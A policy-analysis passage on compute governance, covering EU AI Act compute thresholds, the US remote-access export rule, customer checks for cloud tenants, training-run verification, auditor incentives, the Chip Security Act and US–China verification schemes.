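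When one company fine-tunes another's finished model, meaning it trains the model further, it may be unclear which of them should report. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the company doing the fine-tuning becomes responsible for the model as its provider if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. For the tenant's model, that would be about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so another company could do a lot of further training before becoming responsible.

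### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The model is then presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings further duties on testing, security and incident reports. The Act applies wherever the chips are located, but generally only to models that somebody puts on the EU market, so the tenant does not have to notify the Commission if it keeps its model in China.

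Thresholds can also differ between laws. O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2023 American executive order that required reports on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the tenant's run would not have reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Commission's guidelines let developers calculate their total compute from either the hardware or the model, and accept an error of about 30%. With that margin, a reported total of 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations could mean a true total just over 10²⁵. A regulator should therefore look closely at any figure slightly below the 10²⁵ threshold.

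Developers must also keep technical documentation that states the training compute, training time and energy consumption. The Act allows developers who do not know their energy consumption to estimate it from the computing resources they used. Such an estimate will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is wrong, so an auditor should ask for the electricity readings as a separate check.

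Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers are aimed at the developer, so the Commission would normally have to get a cloud company's invoices through the customer it suspects. It also has to notice when a developer has failed to notify it. The best clue may be that the model performs as well as models known to have needed several times the claimed compute. The Commission can then designate the model as a systemic risk without waiting for the developer.

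### The American remote-access rule

The United States has focused instead on who receives the computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. In July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, and earlier papers say much the same. Those descriptions became outdated on 19 November 2026, when the interim final rule on remote access took effect.

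The licence requirement described earlier depends on how much computing power a foreign data centre provides to covered companies, those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's speed. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each, so an H100 has a TPP of about 15,832 in both 16-bit and 8-bit format. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s exceed the limit.

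This limit restricts computing speed but not how long the computing can run. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s and ran them at 40% utilisation would stay below it, yet would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in total in a little over a year.

BIS adds up the access of all covered companies at a data centre, and across "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that this will require suppliers to look into more distant customers. The outcome is less clear if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated cloud companies. Together, the 2,800 chips could do about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If BIS did not treat the sites as linked, each would be within the limit, and the four cloud companies might not know about each other's rentals.

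Under the rule, if a data centre starts to serve covered companies after the original sale, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale points out that the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries does not apply here. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers access used to train or supply models for covered companies. A tenant with no Chinese owner could therefore still cause a violation by training a model for a Chinese client.

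Data centres that served covered companies above the limit before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. But the rule applies only to data centres outside the United States, according to National Law Review, so it does not cover a Shanghai company that rents the same chips in Texas.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, and that Congress has not passed it. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a covered company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about such past arrangements "significant but contestable". If they are upheld, an operator might have to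 show who used its chips in 2024, and it may no longer have the logs.

### Who checks the customer

Under the rule, a chip supplier should find out how the data centre checks its own customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control from Macau or an embargoed country. The rule is strong because a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

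According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the supplier must also keep records of these checks and warn the buyer that a later change of use may need BIS's approval. The operator checks the tenant, the supplier checks the operator's paperwork, and BIS can ask the supplier for that paperwork. If they found that the tenant had a parent company in China, the operator could lose the rent and the supplier the sale, so fear of a penalty is their main reason to look carefully. As the law firms describe it, the rule doesn't require an independent auditor to repeat the checks.

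In the thorough check that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company collects the customer's registration number, owners and their shares, directors, intended use and sites, and compares the names with the American blacklists. It can then search commercial databases for hidden links between companies. A new shell company won't be on any blacklist, and if its owner is registered somewhere that keeps ownership secret, the databases may have no information on it either.

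The operator could then compare the tenant's order with the tenant's business. A two-year-old company with six employees and no product would struggle to explain why it needs $43 million of computing. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company with a plausible business. The source of the money is harder to disguise, and an auditor could trace the payments back to a company with real revenue. The auditor should also check who holds the administrator accounts and where they log in from, though a tenant can route its connection through another country.

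A check at the start of the contract also goes out of date. A month later, the tenant might be sold to a Shanghai company or sublet its chips to another customer. The rule covers both cases if they take a data centre over the limit, but the operator has to find out about them. The operator could require tenants to disclose their own customers and any change of owner, and an auditor could check a sample of their answers.

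Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors review the checks. BIS's computers would compare the resulting reports with licences and shipping records and flag any customer above the threshold who has no report. This works for customers who buy chips, but cloud customers receive no shipment, so BIS would need the cloud company's billing records to notice a missing report.

An auditor could measure how well the system works by posing as a customer. With BIS's permission, it could set up several companies with increasingly well-hidden Chinese parent companies and have each try to rent 800 H100s. The share that succeeded would be better evidence about the checks than a file of completed forms.

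Knowing who a customer is does not always show whether they are using the chips legally. The exemption for recommender systems excludes anything that generates new content, but a Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 chips under the exemption and train a language model on some of them. The invoice would look the same, so a regulator would need evidence of what the chips computed.

### Proving what a training run did

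A developer could give its auditor all the code, data and saved copies of a model, but few would want to. Researchers are therefore working on proofs that reveal less. In one approach, secure hardware, such as the guarantee processor described earlier, signs reports about the computing work. O'Gara and colleagues treat such reports as a subject for further research.

The simplest proof is a signed log. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and send that fingerprint to the auditor the same day. If the developer later altered a checkpoint, the fingerprint would no longer match. But the developer could have written a false log from the start, so somebody has to test it against the actual work.

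The auditor can do this by repeating parts of the run. It picks a random stretch between two checkpoints, starts from the first with the same data and settings, and checks whether it reaches the second. If the tenant's run is divided into 1,000 stretches and 5% of them are false, 59 random tests would find at least one false stretch with 95% probability, as with dummy servers. The tests would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 53 days on 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $2.5 million, or 6% of the cost of the run.

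*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this kind of check on small image-recognition models. Other researchers then found ways to forge the proofs with less computing than honest training requires. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended the approach to language models and caught the attacks known at the time.

Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow during training. An honest developer's result may therefore not match the auditor's exactly, and a cheat can hide small changes within the tolerance the auditor allows. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU. Their largest model, a version of GPT-2, had 117 million parameters. Training a model of that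 size on 10 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to repeat the work or see the data, but they are very slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024), proving a single training step of a network with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. A large training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps on a model tens of thousands of times bigger.

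Larger experiments would also not solve the problem of unreported training. Much of this research began as a way for developers to prove that they did the training they claim, for example in a dispute over who owns a model, but a regulator is usually more worried about training that a developer did not report. The tenant could give a perfect proof of a small run on 2,500 chips and say nothing about the other 7,500. To rule out a second run, the auditor needs a record of how every chip was used over the 90 days, including signed evidence of the other jobs and power readings for the chips that were supposedly idle.

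## Choosing the auditor and the proof the law accepts

Power readings, rack tests and training records help a regulator only if someone competent examines them and has no reason to ignore a bad result. Avellar and Grunewald name three candidates for this job: the exporter, BIS, and a private auditor accredited by BIS. Exporters and BIS already do some checking, but there is no system for accrediting auditors. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking for exported AI chips but not an independent auditor.

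### Three possible checkers

| | Exporter | BIS | Accredited private auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | What its sales contract allows, which may be nothing after a resale | Can blacklist a company that refuses, but the host government can keep it out | What the licence obliges the importer to grant |
| Skill | Knows the chips best | Knows the law; has few chip specialists | Knows inspection work; would have to learn chip attestation |
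| Capacity | Large, but its local staff mostly sell | 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, for all goods | Grows with the fees |
| Liability | Prosecution if it knew of a diversion | Answers to its inspector general and to Congress | Penalties from BIS, and loss of accreditation |
| Interest in the result | Wants the next sale | Earns nothing from sales, but faces political pressure | Wants to keep the client |

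The exporter's liability could discourage inspections. An exporter must not ignore warning signs, so it has to ask questions if an inspection finds 12 servers missing. An exporter that never visits is less likely to come across such a sign, so a cautious lawyer might prefer fewer visits.

BIS has no sales to protect, but it belongs to a department that also approves exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions on Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. The department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23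 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia, despite its commercial interest, had stopped selling to the company. The delay does not prove bias, because an agency needs evidence that will withstand a challenge, whereas a seller can drop a customer on suspicion.

### How accredited auditors would work

Under Grunewald's proposal, the importer's accredited audit firm would inspect the site according to its approved plan and report any evidence of a violation to BIS.

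BIS could make an audit a condition of each export licence, or it could create a licence exception that lets goods ship without a licence if the buyer uses an approved auditor. The exception would give honest buyers a good reason to accept inspections, because they wouldn't have to wait for a licence. But it would also remove BIS's own review before the sale, so a weak auditor would do more harm than under a licence.

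Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three staff could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. If every American chip planned for 2026 went abroad, his inspection rate would produce about 5,800 visits a year, as calculated earlier. Each person would have to read about eight reports a week with a staff of 14, or about 19 with a staff of six. They could read them all but would have little time to repeat any visits.

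Possible auditors include the Big Four accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. Grunewald also lists manufacturers. If that includes makers of the audited chips, Nvidia could apply to audit its own customers, a role the scheme is meant to take away from the seller. BIS should not accredit an auditor for any goods that it or its parent company designed, built or sold.

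### When the client picks the auditor

Grunewald expects competition between auditors to make inspections cheaper and better, but this will happen only if clients want good inspections. A smuggler wants an inspector who finds nothing, and an honest operator mostly wants a quick, cheap visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

Research in other fields suggests that the problem is serious. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply large brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory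 paid for the inspection than when the buyer paid. They also reported fewer when they had inspected the same factory before.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*). Plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these plants reduced their pollution.

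The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Smoke is also harder to hide than a rack of chips in another building. Still, a fall that large suggests that the auditors could already measure correctly and that the old arrangement had discouraged them from doing so.

### Making a lenient audit unprofitable

BIS could assign auditors itself. Suppose it accredits ten firms. Nine have a 95% chance of finding the missing chips at the imaginary Malaysian data centre, and the tenth, which is lenient, has a 10% chance. If the operator chooses the auditor, it will pick the lenient firm. If BIS picks a firm at random, the chance of detection is 86.5%.

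Rotating firms improves detection further. If the randomly drawn firm also makes the second visit, the chance that at least one of the two visits finds the missing chips is about 92%. If BIS draws again for the second visit, the chance rises to about 98%, because the operator is unlikely to get the lenient firm twice. Rotation is expensive in financial auditing because a new firm takes months to understand a company's accounts. Testing randomly chosen servers takes much less knowledge of the client, so changing firms every year would be reasonable. Tracing a tenant's owners is closer to financial auditing, so a firm doing that work might need two or three years before being replaced.

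Neither measure is enough without repeat inspections, because the fees are tiny compared with the value of the chips. At Grunewald's inspection rate and cost, a site with 10,000 chips would pay its auditor about $25,000 a year. His figures imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, so 500 diverted chips would be worth $25 million.

Suppose an auditor expects to keep the client for five years, worth $125,000, if it ignores the missing chips. If BIS repeats one inspection in 20 and always finds what the auditor left out, the fine has to exceed $2.5 million before honesty pays:

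minimum fine = gain from a false report ÷ chance of being caught

If the operator also offers a bribe of $1 million, the fine would have to be at least $22.5 million, which a small firm could not pay. BIS would then need other threats, such as prosecuting the people who signed the report or making the firm forfeit a large deposit. Under the assumptions above, repeating one visit in 20 would mean about 290 visits a year, roughly the work of two export control officers at the 2025 rate. That is affordable, and probably a better use of the officers' time than first inspections.

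Auditors would face less liability here than in financial auditing, where investors who lose money can sometimes sue the auditor. No customer loses money when a chip is smuggled, so BIS would normally be the only party to bring a case. Grunewald's proposal lets BIS penalise an audit firm that does not carry out its approved plan. A firm that follows a weak plan would avoid a penalty, which makes BIS's approval of the plan the most important decision in the scheme. BIS could instead penalise every missed diversion, but then even an auditor who tested 59 random servers and missed the diversion by chance would be penalised, and audit firms might refuse the risky clients who most need an audit.

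Employees could also report what an auditor ignored. According to Bill Sponsor, the Senate agreed in May 2026 to an amended bill that would have BIS pay people whose original information led to a fine for an export violation, and would forbid employers to retaliate against them. A junior inspector whose manager deleted a finding would then have protection and a financial reason to report it.

### What the Chip Security Act would accept as proof

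The Chip Security Act has changed several times since its introduction in May 2025. Its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, filed a detailed version on 28 June 2026 as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so the details below may still change.

Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names. It need not be part of the chip. Commerce would choose among the three specific kinds of proof and one general category that the text allows.

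| Accepted proof | Who could supply it | What would make it independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Anyone Commerce allows, possibly the operator's own staff | An outside auditor who chooses the date and the servers |
| Periodic company certification that all chips are accounted for | An American company, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable | An outsider who tests a sample of the chips |
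| Delay-based location checks through a trusted landmark server | Whoever runs the landmark, possibly the chip seller | Landmarks under separate control, with the raw timings open to an auditor |
| Other mechanisms, or combinations | Anyone Commerce allows | Depends on the rule |

In the second row, the company clearly certifies itself. The bill's "attestations" are statements by a company, not signed replies from a chip. An American company must also certify that it has continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. This certification must be verifiable, but the bill does not say who should verify it. The condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company on Commerce's reliable list would have to prove.

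For a large American cloud company, this may be good enough. Selling a few hundred chips illegally would risk prosecution and endanger a huge business, and the company already has its own reasons to keep an accurate inventory. But the person who signs could have been deceived. If dummy servers fooled Super Micro's compliance team, as prosecutors allege, an honest manager relying on the team's count could have signed a false certificate.

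The other rows could also end in self-certification. An operator's staff could take the inventory, or Nvidia could run the landmarks and judge the replies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) also points out that "periodic" inspections do not have to be random, so an operator could prepare for each one. Rehman has no legal training, but the Act's wording supports the objection and has not changed on this point since March.

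Commerce could close most of these gaps in its final rule. The text lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a certificate from an established American company but require both timing checks and outside inspections from a new neocloud in Malaysia.

### What companies would have to report

The reporting duty has become weaker. An August 2025 version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required Commerce to impose a notification duty on licence holders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier duty that applied when a company got "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorised place or someone had tampered with it.

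In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a wider reporting duty. Under the text Rehman quotes, Commerce's rule had to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this requirement.

Suppose 300 chips in Malaysia stop responding to the landmark server. Under the early wording, the operator could say it had no credible information about where they were and report nothing. Under the March wording, it would have to tell BIS that the chips had stopped responding once the time for repairs had passed. Under the June wording, the result depends on what Commerce decides. The March duty was the strongest of the three because an operator could not avoid reporting by failing to look for the chips.

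The June text also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a registry of each chip's location and current user, and to demand the information for it from anyone in the supply chain. Rehman wants the registry to be compulsory. Without one, a company certifying that all its chips are accounted for would be working from its own list.

### What the bill would not order

The clause stating that the law does not call for kill switches or geofencing covers any mechanism that may hinder a chip's performance. The text also rules out an order to verify location by physically changing the hardware. These provisions limit what the law directs Commerce to do but leave its powers under other laws intact.

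Because of the hardware limit, this bill would not make the separate secure processors described earlier compulsory as location trackers. It still allows software and firmware methods, which are possible on chips already in use.

Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with the supply of comparable foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

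If the president signed the law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report on possible mechanisms in late July 2027, proposed rules in late September and a final rule by the end of the year. Stronger mechanisms could arrive as late as the end of 2030, because the first assessment of improvements is due two years after enactment and Commerce then has another two years to require them. In that assessment, Commerce must estimate what it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale. This estimate would be valuable, and an independent laboratory could supply it, though the text does not require Commerce to use one.

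### The argument over the bill

Supporters want a basic check that covers the whole chip trade. Senator Elizabeth Warren says officials should be able to tell which country any exported chip goes to, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Huizenga argues that his Chip Security Act extends good security practices that already exist, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

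They also offer the industry something in return. Another draft of the bill, also filed with the House Rules Committee, suggested that better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more partner countries. The June text directs Commerce to recommend such changes but does not guarantee them, so the offer is attractive to honest sellers only if Commerce follows through.

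The industry's objection that tracking is untested has lost some force since Nvidia began requiring foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software. The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that compulsory mechanisms could make chips more vulnerable to attack. Firmware that answers outside messages gives hackers another target, and a list of every AI chip's location would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. The June text requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms, and states that the law does not call for anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. Neither the seller nor a campaigner for the bill is the right party to judge whether a given design meets that standard, because the question is technical.

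Some of the objections depend on which proof Commerce selects. An on-site inventory requires visitors in the building, but it gives hackers no new way in because it adds no code to the chip. A timing check can be done remotely, but it needs software that somebody has to secure.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, but the act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its version of that bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, as MeriTalk reported, while the Senate's version was stalled. By November, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills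 with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the measure in the final defence package. Eastland's unnamed sources said Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, that the text had changed little in negotiations, and that Congress could publish the package within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. A defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the odds are good. But Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip bill from the package.

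If the June wording survives, the Commerce Department will decide during 2027 whether to require any outside checks.

### Two schemes that relied on reports

BIS has already tried something similar to the licence exception that Grunewald proposes. Its Data Center Validated End User programme, created in 2024, let approved data centres receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for inventory logs and half-yearly reports. The programme lasted until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

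The operator wrote the reports, and BIS checked them. Grunewald describes BIS's work as vetting companies, analysing their reports, arranging site visits and withdrawing approval where necessary. The threat of losing approval was useful because an operator that wanted the next generation of chips had a lot to lose. But BIS could learn little from six-monthly reports about the time between them, and it could compare the log with the racks only when it had someone to send. An accredited auditor could have made that comparison before the report reached BIS.

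The Abu Dhabi company G42 has its own assurance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it presents as a way to meet American security and export rules. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 runs the controls, and the reports would naturally go to the Commerce Department.

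Microsoft, G42's American partner, is not an independent auditor, because it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. It does also have an interest in good controls, and at the same time it signed an agreement with G42 on secure and responsible AI, with assurances to both governments. For each year's report, a regulator should ask whether anyone outside G42, its partners and its suppliers tested a random sample of the chips, since certification of the company's procedures would not show that.

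### Audit laws for AI developers

Some laws apply to the developers of AI models, such as one in Illinois that will require independent audits from 2028. These audits add to compute tracking only if the auditor is allowed to recalculate the training compute from scheduler logs, bills and power readings. An auditor asked only whether a developer followed its own safety plan could finish without checking any of these records.

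A compute threshold could also let a developer avoid an audit by under-reporting. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an audit duty used the same threshold, a developer that reported 9 × 10²⁵ operations when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁶ would not be audited. To catch this, the state would have to audit some developers that report just below the threshold, or get totals from the cloud companies. Neither kind of law would help to find a smuggled chip, since a developer's auditor has no reason to visit the broker who sold it.

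### What an audit report must contain

BIS, or any other regulator, should be able to decide from the report what the inspectors established and to repeat their work. A usable report on the Malaysian data centre would contain:

- **The claim.** The auditor should state whether the audit tested the chips' location, the completeness of the list, the identity of the users or the amount of computing, and on which dates.
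- **The source of the list.** If the 10,000 serial numbers came from the operator, the report should give the number of chips that the seller's records show for the same site.
- **The sample.** This includes how many servers the auditor tested, who chose them and how long the operator had to prepare. If 59 of 1,250 servers passed a random test, the report can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% were dummies. It cannot rule out a dozen.
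- **The test on each machine.** Reading a label, switching a server on and obtaining a signed reply from each GPU are very different pieces of evidence, so the report should count them separately.
- **Everything that went wrong.** Locked rooms, chips that did not answer, broken seals and refused requests belong here, with the operator's explanations and what the auditor did to check them.
- **The raw evidence.** A second auditor will need the signed replies, timings, photographs and logs, with a statement of who holds them and for how long.
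- **The auditor's interests.** The report should name whoever chose and paid the firm, and list its previous audits of this operator and any other business with the operator or the chip seller.
- **The signatures.** The people who did the inspection should sign as well as the firm, so that BIS knows whom to question if a second visit finds 500 empty cases.

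## Tracking between governments that distrust each other

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, they would need tracking that both governments trusted. Today's tools cannot provide it, because American companies and agencies built them to enforce American rules. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American auditor, chip designer or enforcement agency, so an audit report that satisfies BIS may be of no use to them.

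### China's objection to location tracking

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in advanced chips, and cited American experts as saying that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor at the time.

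Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoor through which anyone could access or control them remotely. That December, it repeated the denial, saying that Fleet Intelligence was read-only software and that the chips had no kill switch.

Even if all of this is true, a Chinese official still has to consider what Nvidia could do later. Nvidia holds the keys used to sign firmware, runs the servers that check the chips' replies, and has to obey American law. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches would not stop Congress or the Commerce Department from ordering one under a different law.

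Some American research gives China grounds for suspicion. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could reveal where exported chips are and make it possible to deactivate them in countries under export controls. They see this as a benefit because the US government might then allow more sales to third countries. An official in Beijing could reasonably see it as a way to switch off Chinese data centres.

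The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. An agreement would have to cover Huawei's AI chips, and American inspectors would then depend on keys and firmware from a company that has to obey Chinese law.

### What open code can settle

The Fleet Intelligence agent's code is public, so a Chinese data centre could build the program itself and record the traffic leaving its servers. It could then confirm that the program changes no settings and sends its readings only to the expected address, or nowhere in offline mode.

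The agent's code does not reveal what the chip's firmware does. Secure boot shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, which does little to reassure anyone who distrusts Nvidia. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper mainly by researchers at the American research institute RAND, warns that malicious firmware could hide its own faults, because under secure boot the firmware reports on itself.

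The code also doesn't show who has copies of the secret keys or who can sign an update. It may be possible to transfer the signing authority. The RAND researchers suggest revoking the manufacturer's approval key and giving the authority to a verifier that the parties have chosen.

Published code also cannot show what happens to readings after they reach Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia could combine them with other records or keep them for years, and an American court could order it to hand them over.

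### True readings and nothing else

Suppose China has 100,000 AI chips covered by an agreement, and American inspectors want proof that none of them is training a forbidden model. The inspectors must be sure that their equipment's readings are true, even though the Chinese state controls the building. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to deceive them. China must be sure that the equipment reveals nothing else, such as the model itself, military data or a weakness that hackers could use.

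These demands conflict, because inspectors who see more of the code and data are harder to deceive but learn more secrets. One way to reduce the conflict is to let a device examine a lot of information but send out very little. If each of 10,000 devices could send only a pass or a fail once a day, together they would send 10,000 bits a day. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 6.4 trillion bits, so stealing it through these results would take more than a million years.

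However, an encryption key may be only 256 bits long, and 256 dishonest devices could together send one in a day. China would therefore have to check the content of the results as well as their size. If it knew the tests, it could predict most of the answers and investigate any unexplained pattern of failures. But a host that knows the tests can also prepare for them, so the RAND researchers suggest publishing some details of the checks and keeping others secret.

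Belfield describes a test that reveals even less, because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use. The auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The challenges would have to be demanding, since a busy chip can still sign an ordinary one.

### RAND's six layers

The RAND researchers interviewed 18 experts and found six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, which they call layers. A complete layer would establish that declared jobs are what their owner claims and follow the rules, that declared chips run no other jobs, and that no large groups of chips are hidden.

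| Layer | What inspectors would examine | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of code and data | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and factory |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared jobs | Large margins of error |
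| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Only a few loyal people may know about a violation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Using several layers of verification makes cheating much harder. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 94%. In practice, the layers might fail together, because a state that can silence its engineers can also coach them for interviews.

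The first layer would show the most about a chip's work, but the RAND researchers consider it the hardest to secure between rivals. The same chip does the work and reports on it, and its designer has commercial reasons to put speed before security. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and secure start-up technologies. If inspectors found a flaw in the hardware itself, the owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

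### Devices that both sides can take apart

A separate monitoring device can be much simpler than an AI chip, so two governments have a better chance of checking it. Under the RAND proposal, they would agree on one open design, perhaps after developing it together, and oversee its manufacture. They would scan the finished devices and dismantle a random sample to compare with the design.

Suppose a factory makes 10,300 devices for 10,000 servers. Chinese engineers then choose 300 at random and take them apart, which destroys them. If 1% of the devices had a hidden circuit, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one device had such a circuit, the chance would be about 3%.

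Checking only a sample of the devices protects the American inspectors better than their Chinese hosts, because the Americans mainly worry about large-scale cheating, which would require tampering with many devices, whereas a single device that spies could harm China. China would get more protection from keeping the devices off the internet and controlling everything that leaves the building. Keeping them offline would also prevent the United States from sending a command to thousands of devices at once.

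The engineers must also be able to recognise a hidden circuit. The RAND researchers list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem. This is a good reason to keep the device simple, even if a more complex one could run better tests.

To repeat part of a Chinese training run, inspectors would need a computer that both sides trust. In the RAND proposal, the American side would supply and operate the machines in an inner room. China would control the outer room, block radio signals, and search people as they left. This would assure China that its model had stayed inside and the Americans that nobody had altered their machines.

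### Readings from outside the chip

Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would check whether it fits the declared job. Taps would work best between individual chips, but manufacturers often build those connections into the same package as the chip. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. If the data is encrypted, inspectors could use the recordings only if the operator shared the key.

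Power meters reveal fewer secrets, but they are imprecise. Suppose they could account for only 90% of the work of the 100,000 chips. The other 10% is the work of 10,000 chips, which could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The meters would then be too imprecise to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but they could still help to enforce one of 10²⁷.

An operator can also disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could make training look like inference, the running of a finished model, if it accepted perhaps 20% slower training. They propose letting inspectors see the code briefly while measuring how much power the chips use for approved work. Later, the inspectors would need only new power readings to compare with the first ones.

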